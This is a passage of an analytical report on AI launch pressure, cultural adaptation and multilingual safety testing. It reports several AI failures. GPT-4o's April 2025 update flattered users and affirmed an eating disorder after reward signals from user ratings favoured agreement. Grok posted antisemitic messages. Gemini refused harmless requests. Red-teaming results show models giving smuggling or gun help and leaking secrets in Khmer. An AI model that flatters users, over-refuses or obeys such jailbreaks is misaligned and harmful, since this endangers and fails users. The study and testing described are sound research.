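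OpenAI's own summary of the red-teaming is also too generous. In a submission in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company says red-teamers had access for several months before deployment. GPT-4o launched on May 13, about ten weeks after red-teaming began in early March, and the red-teaming continued for another six weeks. "Several months" fits the voice feature, which OpenAI held back, better than the text version released in May. The card does not give dates for each phase, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many of the 100 testers had finished before the launch.

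The voice tests show what OpenAI could fix with the extra time. In rare cases, the model began imitating the person speaking to it. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice much like the tester's. OpenAI restricted the model to a few approved voices and added a program that ends the conversation if the voice changes. It also trained the model to refuse to identify people by their voices, and correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%. The safeguards could still block harmless conversations in languages other than English.

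The short week of testing did not lead to any known disaster. Employees had expected the model to pass, and it did. OpenAI rated three of the four kinds of catastrophic risk as low and the fourth, persuasion, as borderline medium, and its rules allowed release at those levels. It published these details on August 8, 87 days after the launch.

The Post blames the hurry on the launch date but does not say why OpenAI's leaders chose it. Google's annual developer conference opened on May 14, the day after the launch. The timing suggests OpenAI wanted to announce first, but a company can plan an announcement around a rival's event without cutting tests.

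### The flattering update of April 2025

By April 2025, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. It released another on April 24 and 25. This version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. It could also encourage someone's anger or support an impulsive decision. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT's response included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

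OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several "reward signals" and adjusts the model to give more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal probably rewarded flattery. OpenAI thinks it also weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. Other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations, may have contributed. Each change looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately.

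The company then ran its usual checks before release. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. A small group of ordinary users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk to the model and judge how it felt to use, a step it informally calls a "vibe check". Some thought the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically report flattery. No test before release measured flattery, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and had researchers working on related problems.

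OpenAI gave favourable user results more weight than the concerns of some of its expert testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The mistake is understandable, because the user results were clear and the testers could not say exactly what was wrong. But both the model and the results were unreliable because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, then took their approval as evidence that it was good.

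More time would probably not have solved this problem. A longer A/B test would have collected more thumbs-up ratings from people who enjoyed the flattery, making the case for release look stronger. OpenAI needed a different test, or a rule that let its expert testers block the launch.

OpenAI decided by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, "across every culture and context". Even a few days of bad advice could reach a great many people, some of whom were probably making serious decisions.

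OpenAI also promised to treat problems of personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It added tests for flattery, planned to let volunteers try some versions early, and said it would announce even small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. These promises give testers more authority, but OpenAI still decides how much weight to give their concerns.

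OpenAI doesn't mention rivals in this explanation or say that anybody was short of time, so the link to competition is an inference. A company that could lose users to another chatbot has a strong reason to trust a test of what users like, but a company without rivals might also want people to enjoy its product and use it more. This case is much better evidence that commercial measures can outweigh a safety concern than that competition made OpenAI hurry.

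### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in California that August. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that CEO Sam Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google's new Gemini model, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety work into one week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death and blamed misuse of the product.

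The one-week figure matches the Post's report from a year earlier, so the complaint is probably not independent evidence for it. The claim about Google's launch goes beyond the Post's report, and the family would need emails or testimony to prove it. Even if they did, the tests that OpenAI squeezed into a week were for catastrophic risks such as biological attacks, so a longer version might have found nothing wrong with how GPT-4o answered a suicidal teenager. To connect the rush to the death, the family would have to show that the hurry also cut tests of such conversations, or that more red-teaming would have exposed the danger.

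Other families have sued OpenAI. Whatever the courts decide, lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal messages and employees to testify under oath. Musk's suit led to Campbell's testimony about the Indian test, even though the suit concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a business.

### Grok, July 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers questions on the social network X, which Musk also owns. In late June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was too "woke" and relied too much on established news media, and he announced that xAI would retrain it. eWeek's *Everything to Know About Grok 4* recounts what followed. On July 4 Musk told users that they should notice a difference. The new system prompt told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as it could support them well.

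A few days later Grok was posting antisemitic messages on X and praising Hitler. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, while people were still discussing the posts. On July 12 the company blamed the posts on a different set of instructions from the one most critics had noticed, according to the software developer Willison (2025). Three days later xAI changed Grok 4's prompt, telling the model to form its own views instead of relying on what Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok had said. Willison explains that xAI also told the model not to trust what other people wrote online about its identity, because Grok 4 had given its surname as Hitler.

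A company can change a system prompt quickly, which is useful in an emergency. OpenAI used one to reduce ChatGPT's flattery overnight. But a company can introduce a fault just as quickly, and it may not repeat its tests for what looks like a small change of wording. It is not publicly known whether xAI tested the July instructions before using them.

The prompt may be only part of the explanation. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change to the instructions could not push other companies' models into such behaviour. If so, Grok's earlier safety training must have been weak. This is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving several models the same instructions.

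The other criticism is that xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, which Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* a week after the launch. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, said that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own but at least tested their models before release and recorded what they found. "xAI does not," he wrote. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it was false that the company had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. Futurism, which reported the exchange, also mentions an anonymous researcher who tried Grok 4 and found no meaningful safeguards.

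xAI may have tested the model without publishing a system card, but outsiders would still be unable to judge the work. Hendrycks's reply also covers only dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons. A company could test these carefully and still fail to notice that its chatbot praised Hitler. According to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*, a 2026 article about Musk's testimony, xAI has since started to issue safety cards, though Musk admitted in court that he didn't know what they were.

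xAI certainly wanted to compete. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that the model set records on several benchmarks, after xAI had trained it with more than ten times the computing power of its predecessor. The company sold access to businesses immediately and charged $300 a month for its most expensive subscription. It may have skipped the card to launch sooner, but no insider has said so publicly. It may also have attached little importance to such documents, as Musk's testimony suggests.

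Competition explains the antisemitic posts even less well. Musk gave a political reason for changing Grok and did not mention matching a rival. TechRadar's *xAI debuts powerful Grok 4 AI model* argues that xAI could hardly call the posts a technical error when Musk had repeatedly insisted on a politically incorrect chatbot. An owner with strong opinions and the power to change a product overnight can cause this kind of failure even without competition.

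### How strong is the evidence?

The table separates three claims that people often treat as one: that a company cut or overruled a check, that this caused the fault, and that competition was the reason. "Strong" means the company has confirmed the claim or anyone can verify it. "Moderate" means the claim is based on testimony, several insiders or internal documents. "Weak" means it is mostly inferred from timing or motive.

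| Case | Did the company skip, cut or overrule a check? | Did this cause the fault? | Was competition the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing test in India, 2022 | Moderate: testimony and insider accounts, which Microsoft disputes | Weak: the safety board might have approved the model | Weak: the test began before ChatGPT appeared |
| Bing launch, February 2023 | Moderate: Microsoft missed complaints and reportedly ignored a warning | Moderate: users in India had reported similar behaviour | Moderate: employees and documents describe greater risk-taking after ChatGPT |
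| GPT-4o launch, May 2024 | Strong: OpenAI confirmed the "squeezed" week | No evidence of a danger that the squeezed tests missed | Weak: the date of Google's event and a disputed lawsuit |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Strong: OpenAI says it launched despite testers' doubts | Strong: OpenAI says it should have listened to them | Weak: OpenAI relied on users' approval but did not mention rivals |
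| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Weak: xAI's testing of the new instructions is unknown | Weak: the instructions contributed, but the role of testing is unclear | No evidence: Musk's stated reason was political |
| Grok 4 launch, July 2025 | Strong for the missing system card, weak for missing tests | No evidence that publishing a card would have prevented a fault | Weak: xAI was competing, but nobody has explained the omission |

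No entry in the last column is "strong". Competition may have mattered less than critics think, but companies also have good reasons not to write down that they cut a safety check to beat a rival. Such a motive may come out only through anonymous employees or court documents.

These cases also can't show how often a hurried launch goes wrong, because most of them became famous by going wrong. Suppose companies launch 100 products, 80 of them in a hurry, and 5% of both the hurried and unhurried launches fail. Four hurried products and one other will fail. Someone who studies only those five failures will find that four were rushed and may well conclude that rushing is dangerous, even though it made no difference to the failure rate in this example.

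Journalists can make this bias worse without doing anything wrong. After a scandal, they look for deadlines that were too short and employees who had doubts, and most large companies have both. They have less reason to investigate a launch that went well. Adding other scandals, such as Google's Gemini image generator in 2024 or Grok's image editing in January 2026, would not correct the bias, because they are failures too. A better study would choose a period, list every major release in it, record how long each company tested and what its testers advised, and only then count the failures.

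Even that study would miss failures that nobody noticed. Gupta's complaint stayed on a support forum for three months and became news only after an American newspaper columnist had a similar conversation.

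## What does culturally sensitive design require, and how long does it take?

Microsoft missed a warning from India because it had nobody who both read users' complaints and could act on them. A developer that adapts a product to many languages and customs needs people who will notice such faults wherever the product is used. It also needs data in those languages and specialists who know the local rules.

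Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of this work in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*. In June and July 2025 they interviewed ten AI developers and seven specialists in fields such as farming and medicine about eight AI products, which served seven countries in 18 languages. Non-profits ran all eight products and offered them free, though a technology company did the technical work on six.

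| Product | Purpose | Users | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VetBot | Advice on sick farm animals | Under 500 | India |
| FarmerChat | Farming advice | About 15,000 farmers | Ethiopia, India, Kenya, Nigeria |
| PROMPTS | Text messages for pregnant women and new mothers | About 350,000 women | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria |
| CataractBot | Questions before and after eye surgery | About 2,000 patients | India |
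| ASHABot | Help for community health workers | About 5,000 workers | India |
| ReadAI | Tests of children's reading | About 5,000 children | India, Colombia |
| Shiksha Copilot | Lesson plans | About 1,100 teachers | India |
| LegalTranslateAI | Translation of court judgments | About 120,000 judgments | India, Bangladesh |

Two of the four researchers had helped build three of these products. They did not take part in the interviews, but their work on the products could still have influenced the study's account of what worked.

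### From choosing a model to reading the logs

Developers start by looking for a model that works in their users' language, and sometimes they need more than one. The Shiksha Copilot team needed lesson plans in Kannada, a major language of southern India. They found that GPT-4 wrote good plans in English but struggled in Kannada, while an Indian model, Sarvam 2B, wrote fluent Kannada but weaker plans. The team therefore had GPT-4 write each plan in English and Sarvam translate it.

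Some users had no suitable model. FarmerChat worked in two parts of Ethiopia, one where people speak Amharic and one where they speak Oromo. Most models gave some support to Amharic but none to Oromo. Models could write Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, but the team had no software that could recognise it when farmers spoke.

Most teams judged a model's language skills informally, but FarmerChat's team compared speech recognisers on hand-transcribed recordings of its own users. The test gave extra weight to words for crops, pests, diseases, units and numbers, which made up about a fifth of the farmers' vocabulary. If the software mistakes "masoor" (red lentil) for "mushroom", it will answer the wrong question. The team repeated the test whenever a new speech model came out.

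Developers and local experts also compile glossaries. In the Indian state of Bihar, many farmers mix Bhojpuri words into their Hindi, and models handle Bhojpuri much worse than Hindi. FarmerChat's team listed the common Bhojpuri words so that the software could convert them to Hindi before it processed the question.

When no usable model exists, someone has to collect the speech or text to train one. ReadAI records the mistakes children make when reading aloud in Hindi or Marathi. Existing speech recognisers, designed for adults, performed badly on children's voices. They also tend to correct the mistakes a reading test needs to catch. ReadAI's parent organisation therefore collected about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children. Trained annotators labelled the recordings with help from 2,900 volunteers, who worked through 33,000 samples in 475 hours.

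That is about ten minutes per volunteer. One person working full time would need about twelve weeks for the same work, so a large organisation can save a lot of calendar time by dividing it up, but it also has to find the volunteers and get consent from the children's parents. ReadAI's team also lost time because it had to collect data twice. It first recorded children with noise-cancelling microphones, and the resulting model did poorly in the noisy places where children take reading tests.

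PROMPTS needed labelled text because women often mixed local languages with English in one message, and ready-made software could not reliably identify what they were asking. People labelled roughly 100,000 messages by hand to train a filter that identifies each message's subject and estimates its urgency. If each message took half a minute, labelling would have taken more than 800 hours.

Products also have to follow local rules, which translation alone would miss. Indian teachers submit their lesson plans to supervisors, so they wouldn't use even a good plan if it was in the wrong format. The state of Telangana requires a different format from neighbouring Karnataka. The government of Andhra Pradesh promotes natural farming, so FarmerChat answers farmers there only from that state's documents. ASHABot rejects questions about the sex of an unborn baby because Indian law prohibits revealing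 it. These rules can also change. When Rajasthan began paying families that had a baby girl, ASHABot couldn't answer questions about the scheme until experts added it.

Experts then review the output. Doctors checked everything CataractBot wrote before patients saw it. PROMPTS sent its Swahili answers directly, but staff checked those in Hausa, a major West African language, until the developers trusted the model. For Shiksha Copilot, teachers had to review roughly 800 lesson plans for each of six grades, or about 4,800 per state. At 15 minutes each, that would take about 1,200 hours, and they would have to repeat it whenever the curriculum changed. One expert involved thought this workload threatened the project's future.

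The final source of corrections is field feedback. Experts received daily logs of conversations with ASHABot and CataractBot, while VetBot's volunteers trained farmers to use the product and passed on their complaints. Experts found that VetBot recommended treatments for goats when farmers asked about lambs. The Tamil word for lamb, "semmari aadu", contains the word for goat, "aadu", so the software retrieved the wrong advice. The advice would have looked sensible to a reviewer who didn't know Tamil.

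### Cheap fixes and expensive ones

Most teams began by rewriting the model's prompt, because this required few resources. It worked for broad cultural differences. When Shiksha Copilot's model suggested Caesar salad to explain vitamins to rural Indian children, the developers told it to use Indian examples. They also divided Karnataka into three regions with different food, plants and dialects, generated examples for each, and let teachers choose.

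Prompts worked less well for dialects. Farmers in Tamil Nadu used several words for "fever" that VetBot didn't recognise. The developers added these words to the prompt, but there were too many similar cases to keep up with, so they asked farmers to write or speak in "standard Tamil" instead. FarmerChat's Bhojpuri glossary worked better because Bhojpuri-speaking farmers also used Hindi, which models handled fairly well. But one of FarmerChat's experts thought a large product could hardly keep up with words used only in a small area, at least for now.

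The expensive alternative is to train a model further. PROMPTS did this because existing models offered very little support for languages such as Hausa and Xhosa. A FarmerChat developer estimated that about 80% of the effort in such training goes into collecting and preparing data, and faster computers don't remove that work. A trained model can also become outdated, as when commercial models eventually outperformed PROMPTS's Swahili model. That is a good reason to try cheaper fixes first, but commercial models may take much longer to improve in smaller languages.

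AI has made some adaptation less work. For *Cultivar* (2026), a language model adapted a translation test to particular places, and people who knew both the language and the place checked its changes, which took between 4 and 12 hours. But a test set is easier to check than a medical chatbot, which can receive any question. *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), a study of maths problems that AI had adapted for different cultures, also warns that easier adaptation can make human checking harder. A reviewer has to find subtle cultural errors in fluent, plausible text, and there may be far more text to read.

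### What the non-profit teams left out

The teams worked systematically on accuracy and obvious dangers. But according to Dennison and colleagues, the teams gave no attention to subtler harms such as cultural, caste and identity bias, because they had limited time and resources. For example, a veterinary chatbot might give correct advice about a sick goat but speak less respectfully to farmers whose surnames suggest a low caste.

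One developer also said that safeguards on topics such as self-harm can fail in other languages. The developer was particularly worried about suicide because people often speak of it indirectly. A team that barely has the resources to make a product work in Hausa is unlikely to have specialists who can test whether its safeguards detect indirect references to suicide.

Scarcity explains these omissions better than competition for customers does, since the products were free and non-profits ran them. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) describes the same scarcity among researchers in poorer countries, who often have little computing power or labelled data. They use existing models with safety filters that developers designed in English.

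The study can't completely rule out commercial pressure. The technology companies that did the technical work on six of the projects may have had their own reasons to move quickly, and a donor's deadline can be as strict as an investor's. Competition can also cause scarcity indirectly, because a non-profit with no rival for its users may still have to compete with companies like Google for engineers. An African developer said many non-profits can't match the salaries that large technology companies offer AI specialists.

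A company that releases a chatbot without testing it for caste bias may have left out the test because it was racing its rivals, but these non-profit projects left it out too, and they weren't selling anything. To blame the race, critics would need evidence that the company had the money and people for the test, or could have found them, and dropped the test to launch sooner.

### The people who would have to wait

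A PROMPTS developer gave the strongest argument against waiting for better technology. The developer said that if the team had waited a year for OpenAI's models to become good enough, there would have been "hundreds of thousands of moms that may not have had their questions answered".

The service receives nearly 12,000 questions a day, and its AI handles about 80% of them, or roughly 3.5 million a year. If the AI had been delayed, some women could have asked the service's human staff instead, but staff could hardly have dealt with that many questions. A delay would have hurt women who had few other places to ask, just as a wrong answer would.

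PROMPTS also limited what the AI could do. Its filter sent urgent and medical questions to people, and staff checked the answers in languages where the model was unproven. The team could start early because it kept the riskiest work away from the AI. But this arrangement needs enough staff. ASHABot forwarded questions it couldn't answer to local experts, who were busy and often replied too late. By then the health workers had looked for an answer elsewhere or, in some cases, left the patient without guidance.

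*Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* takes a similar position on schools, arguing that people should review what the models write, and that unreliable output is not a reason to withhold AI from communities that may need it most. The case for an early release is weaker when people already have a product that works, as they may in a crowded market, or when the developer has no plan for finding mistakes.

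### How commercial teams adapt their products

Apple does some of the same work with far more money. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) explains that the company added languages in phases to keep quality high and avoid making the models worse in languages they already supported. Native speakers wrote hundreds of test prompts for each language because reviewers found translated ones unnatural. Even so, 80% of the examples in the later stages of training were in English.

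Apple competes with Google and many others, so its phased approach shows that a company under commercial pressure can still delay support for a language until it works better. Speakers of the later languages therefore wait longer for the product.

Judging whether answers sound natural also takes a lot of people. *MENLO* (2025) used 184 people. An outside supplier provided three reviewers in each of 47 languages, and the researchers hired an expert in each of 43. All of them were judging the quality of the language rather than medical or legal advice.

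A large company can afford this. The Hans India's *Meta Hiring US Contractors to Build Hindi AI Chatbots for India* cites a Business Insider report that Meta offered contractors up to $55 an hour to create chatbot characters for countries including India, Indonesia and Mexico. At that rate, one full-time specialist in each of 43 languages would cost about $4.7 million a year. Managers, test software and experts in medicine or law would add to the cost, but the total would still be small for a company that spends billions on data centres. When a very large company neglects a language, the more likely reasons are a shortage of data or suitable specialists, low expected sales, or a decision to launch before the work is finished.

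Smaller firms can find the work much harder. For *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India*, Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior employees at four organisations that build or deploy medical scribes, software that listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Consultations in busy Indian government hospitals last about two minutes, compared with about 18 in richer countries. Relatives often speak for the patient, nurses interrupt, and people switch languages mid-sentence.

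Test data from elsewhere doesn't reflect this. Jaiswal and colleagues compared three collections of simulated conversations, using 150 from each. In the two Western collections, doctors spoke about twice as many words as patients, and almost nobody interrupted. In the Indian one, patients spoke more than doctors, and 12% of the turns contained interruptions. A company that translated the Western conversations into Hindi would still be testing its scribe on the wrong kind of consultation. The Indian conversations were also simulated, so real ones may differ.

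One of the four organisations had been collecting data for three years. The models it had trained further on this data still covered fewer languages, and its representative mentioned only Hindi and a mixture of Malayalam and English. The representative said the organisation judged its product mainly by cost and time. All four organisations had clinicians check the results. Two reported about 2,500 and 1,100 deployments in hospitals and clinics, but hospitals can't compare the products because each organisation used its own tests. Greater accuracy may therefore win a company few extra customers. The sample is small and the organisations described their own work, so other developers may be more or less careful.

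In ordinary commercial software, the schedule can be even tighter. Griveau (2025) writes in *Reshaping SaaS Localization With Automation and Risk-Based Thinking* that new features can appear daily and translators must keep up. The article quotes a description of a workplace with no localisation team, where people post translation requests in a chat channel for product managers. This is one practitioner's view, and most of the translation involves menus and messages rather than advice. But a company that organises translation this way has nobody whose job is to ask whether the product suits its readers.

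### Years of recordings, weeks between models

The longest part of cultural adaptation is often collecting data in low-resource languages, which have little digital text or speech for training and testing models. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and five African partners collected speech for 27 languages between January 2021 and March 2024. The African partners led the collection and kept ownership of the data.

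For 19 of the languages, the partners asked people to describe pictures in their own words. This produced about 14,100 hours of speech. Paid local experts transcribed about 2,340 of those hours, and a second person independently checked more than 30% of the transcribed recordings.

The researchers then trained three speech models on this data. Before training, Whisper-Large-v3 made more errors than there were words, because it inserted words that nobody had said. Training cut its errors by 58%, to about 51% of the number of words. The best of the three models had an error rate of 42%. These figures somewhat overstate the models' errors, because some African languages build very long words and one wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error. Even so, 39 months of data collection did not produce a speech recogniser that a clinic could trust without checking its output.

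African Next Voices, another speech project, took less time. Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025) had worked on it with colleagues for two years when they released their data. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages and a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. The grant comes to about $244 per hour of speech, or $122,000 per language. The full cost was probably higher, because Meta also contributed. Even $122,000 may look like a poor investment for a language with few paying customers.

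New models appear much faster. GPT-4 led an index of AI capability kept by the research group Epoch AI for about a year after its release in March 2023. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median time at the top has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At that pace, the top model would change about 24 times during a collection as long as Google's.

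In *The Release Clock*, the blogger Segreto (2026) similarly found that seven leading developers together released a major model every 38 days on average in 2023 and every 8 days in the first half of 2026. The 8-day figure exaggerates the pressure on any one team because it combines seven companies' releases. Each company averaged one major model about every eight weeks. Eight weeks is far too short to record a new language, but long enough for native speakers to write a few hundred prompts or check a small test set.

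However, a company can reuse its recordings across releases. Google's data improved three quite different speech models, and FarmerChat's team used the same transcripts to test each new speech recogniser. A company that starts early can compile glossaries, collect recordings and recruit local reviewers while its engineers work on other things. It then needs to repeat only the tests and expert reviews for each new model. Cultural work is therefore possible on a short release cycle, but very hard to begin after the company has chosen a launch date.

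If developers leave this work undone, users may have to do it. For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues interviewed 27 people at 21 small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. The AI tools produced drafts easily, but often got local institutions, language or images of African people wrong. Workers rewrote the drafts, looked up local sources and tried other tools, and sometimes gave up when the repairs took more effort than the draft was worth. The developers never had to pay for the time spent on these repairs or include it in a launch schedule. Models have improved a great deal since the interviews, so workers may need to make fewer repairs now.

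## What is missed when AI products reach new cultures quickly?

The Kenyan and Nigerian workers could see the errors in the AI drafts they corrected, but users can't fix a weak safeguard because they usually don't know about it until it fails. Since 2025, several research teams have measured how well safeguards work in languages other than English, with more mixed results than the usual warnings suggest.

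### Do safeguards weaken outside English?

Much of the worry comes from early tests with MultiJail, a set of 3,150 harmful requests in ten languages. In those tests, models gave unsafe answers much more often in low-resource languages than in English. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 13 newer models and 81,900 answers. On average, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

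The average hides large differences between models. In the table, a positive number means that a model was less safe in the low-resource languages.

| Model | Gap in unsafe answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| EXAONE 3.5 (small version) | +9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 (small version) | +17.4 |

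Lee and colleagues mark only the gaps for Qwen and Mistral as statistically significant. Results for most of the leading models were almost the same across the two groups of languages, while results for some smaller or freely downloadable models differed more. The developers have since replaced several of these models, so the figures are for products from about a year ago.

Models can even be less safe in English than in other languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran MultiJail ten times on each of 61 combinations of model and settings, collecting 1.9 million answers. In 22 of the combinations, the model failed most often in English. This was true of every version of Grok they tested, and Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models followed the older pattern and often did worst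 in Swahili or Javanese.

A model might seem safe in Bengali only because it doesn't understand the question. Zhang and colleagues checked this for Grok and found signs of incomprehension in about 2% of its answers, too few to explain the result. But models were less consistent in low-resource languages, where they might refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A tester who asks each question once can easily miss this.

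MultiJail translates the same requests into every language, so, like the hypothetical test of direct statements about suicide, it can't measure whether a model recognises a danger that local people express in their own way. Native speakers also traced some of the most extreme differences between languages on particular requests to serious mistranslations, although translation quality explained only about 1% of such differences overall.

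### When the setting changes as well as the language

Lee and colleagues built their own test to separate language from local context. Experts wrote or adapted 1,235 harmful requests about dangers such as weapons, terrorism, crime and military secrets. They translated them all into Korean. They also rewrote 670 so that American places and institutions became Korean ones, and presented both versions in both languages. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on a similar subject, to catch models that refuse everything.

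Across 14 models, answers in Korean scored about 10 points lower on a 100-point scale of harmful content, and a Korean setting lowered the score by another 4 or 5 points. Researchers had expected the models' safeguards to work less well in Korean settings because companies had designed them with America in mind.

Part of the safety advantage in Korean probably came from how the requests were written. Most used tricks to get around a model's safeguards, and some of these may work less well in translation. When the researchers asked for the same harmful help directly, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models were less safe. Korean is also a well-resourced language from a rich country, so the result may not hold for Khmer or Hausa.

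Average scores can hide failures that appear in individual answers. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States but planned one from China to Korea. Claude Opus 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving detailed help with an illegal gun when the request mentioned Dallas but refusing when it mentioned Incheon. Lee and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

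This kind of test takes time to write. Adapting each request to Korea took 30 to 60 minutes, so the 670 local requests would have taken roughly 335 to 670 hours. Ten people could do that in one or two working weeks, so a company could finish before a major launch if it had already found the people.

Models seem to do worse on tests that start from local conflicts. For *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026), researchers with regional expertise wrote 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion, health rumours and politics in South Asia. Native speakers translated them into 12 languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. Ten models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, produced 60,000 answers, of which 18.7% were unsafe and another 18.4% were refusals. Two small models from Qwen and Mistral gave unsafe answers nearly half the time.

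A model's answers to the same prompt received the same safety verdict in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. This measure is very strict, so the low figure doesn't mean that models behave almost at random. If each of the other 11 translations independently had an 83% chance of matching the first, all 12 would agree only about 13% of the time. The verdicts also came from another AI model, GPT-4o, which sometimes disagreed with human reviewers. A refusal in one language counted as a mismatch with a safe answer in another. For these reasons, the share of answers judged unsafe is the more useful result.

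### Can a longer test fix this?

Some of the weakness probably comes from how developers train their models. A model turns each request into a long list of numbers, and similar requests usually get similar lists. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared these lists for harmful requests in English and in low-resource languages. Within one language, literal translations and local adaptations had similar lists, but neither kind was closely linked to the patterns that English safety training had produced. This evidence is a correlation. If it reflects the cause, longer tests would reveal the problem, but developers would have to train the model differently to fix it.

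Claims about the languages covered by safety training data can be misleading. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) audited about 20 safety datasets that covered Hausa, Swahili or French. Claims of wide language coverage were often wrong for individual languages, and the gaps were generally worst in the languages with the fewest resources. A company could therefore sincerely report that it had tested a model in Hausa, even if the dataset it used was far weaker than its English one.

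### Singapore's red-teaming exercises

In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital industries, organised a test of AI models for cultural stereotypes. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries took part, in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Before the event, online workshops identified which stereotypes mattered most in each country, and India's experts added caste to the list. The participants then tested models from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore without knowing which was which, and they had to write as ordinary users rather than as attackers.

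In half a day, participants submitted 2,209 model answers that they thought were biased, and trained reviewers accepted 1,335. In 86.1% of the accepted cases, a single message was enough to produce the biased answer. Flattering questions worked particularly well. For example, models answered when asked which South Korean province had the prettiest people, though they might have avoided naming the ugliest.

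Of the accepted cases, 69.4% were in regional languages and 30.6% in English. Participants may have been better at finding faults in a language they knew well, and some models lacked full support for some of the languages. IMDA's figures also don't include the number of failed attempts. The split therefore doesn't mean that the models were more than twice as biased in regional languages, and IMDA itself treats the results as indicative.

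The exercise gives stronger evidence of how quickly the right people can find problems. Half a day would fit into almost any launch schedule, but preparation and review took much longer, and IMDA found the work very resource-intensive.

IMDA's next exercise, with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, tested whether AI apps could keep information secret. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant needed over an hour and 58 techniques to make an app reveal its secret in English. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, the same app revealed it at once in response to a simple question. This is a single example, presumably chosen because it was dramatic. But GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that, according to officials, the wider results also showed weaker protection in regional languages.

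### Google's historical images

A product can also fail because its maker tried to fix a bias. Earlier image generators often drew white people when users asked for a doctor or a businessman. Before launching an image feature in its Gemini chatbot in February 2024, Google adjusted the system to show a range of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users soon got pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that some requests for white people appeared to fail.

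Google paused Gemini's images of people three weeks after launching the feature. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, blamed two faults (Raghavan, 2024). Google had not taught the system when showing a range of people would be wrong, as in a historical scene or a request for a particular kind of person. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests that it misclassified as sensitive.

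The first fault was a design choice that made sense for generic requests, such as someone walking a dog, where the user may be happy to see anybody. It did not make sense for requests about a particular society, such as a German soldier in 1943. A historian could have found the problem within minutes by requesting a few famous scenes.

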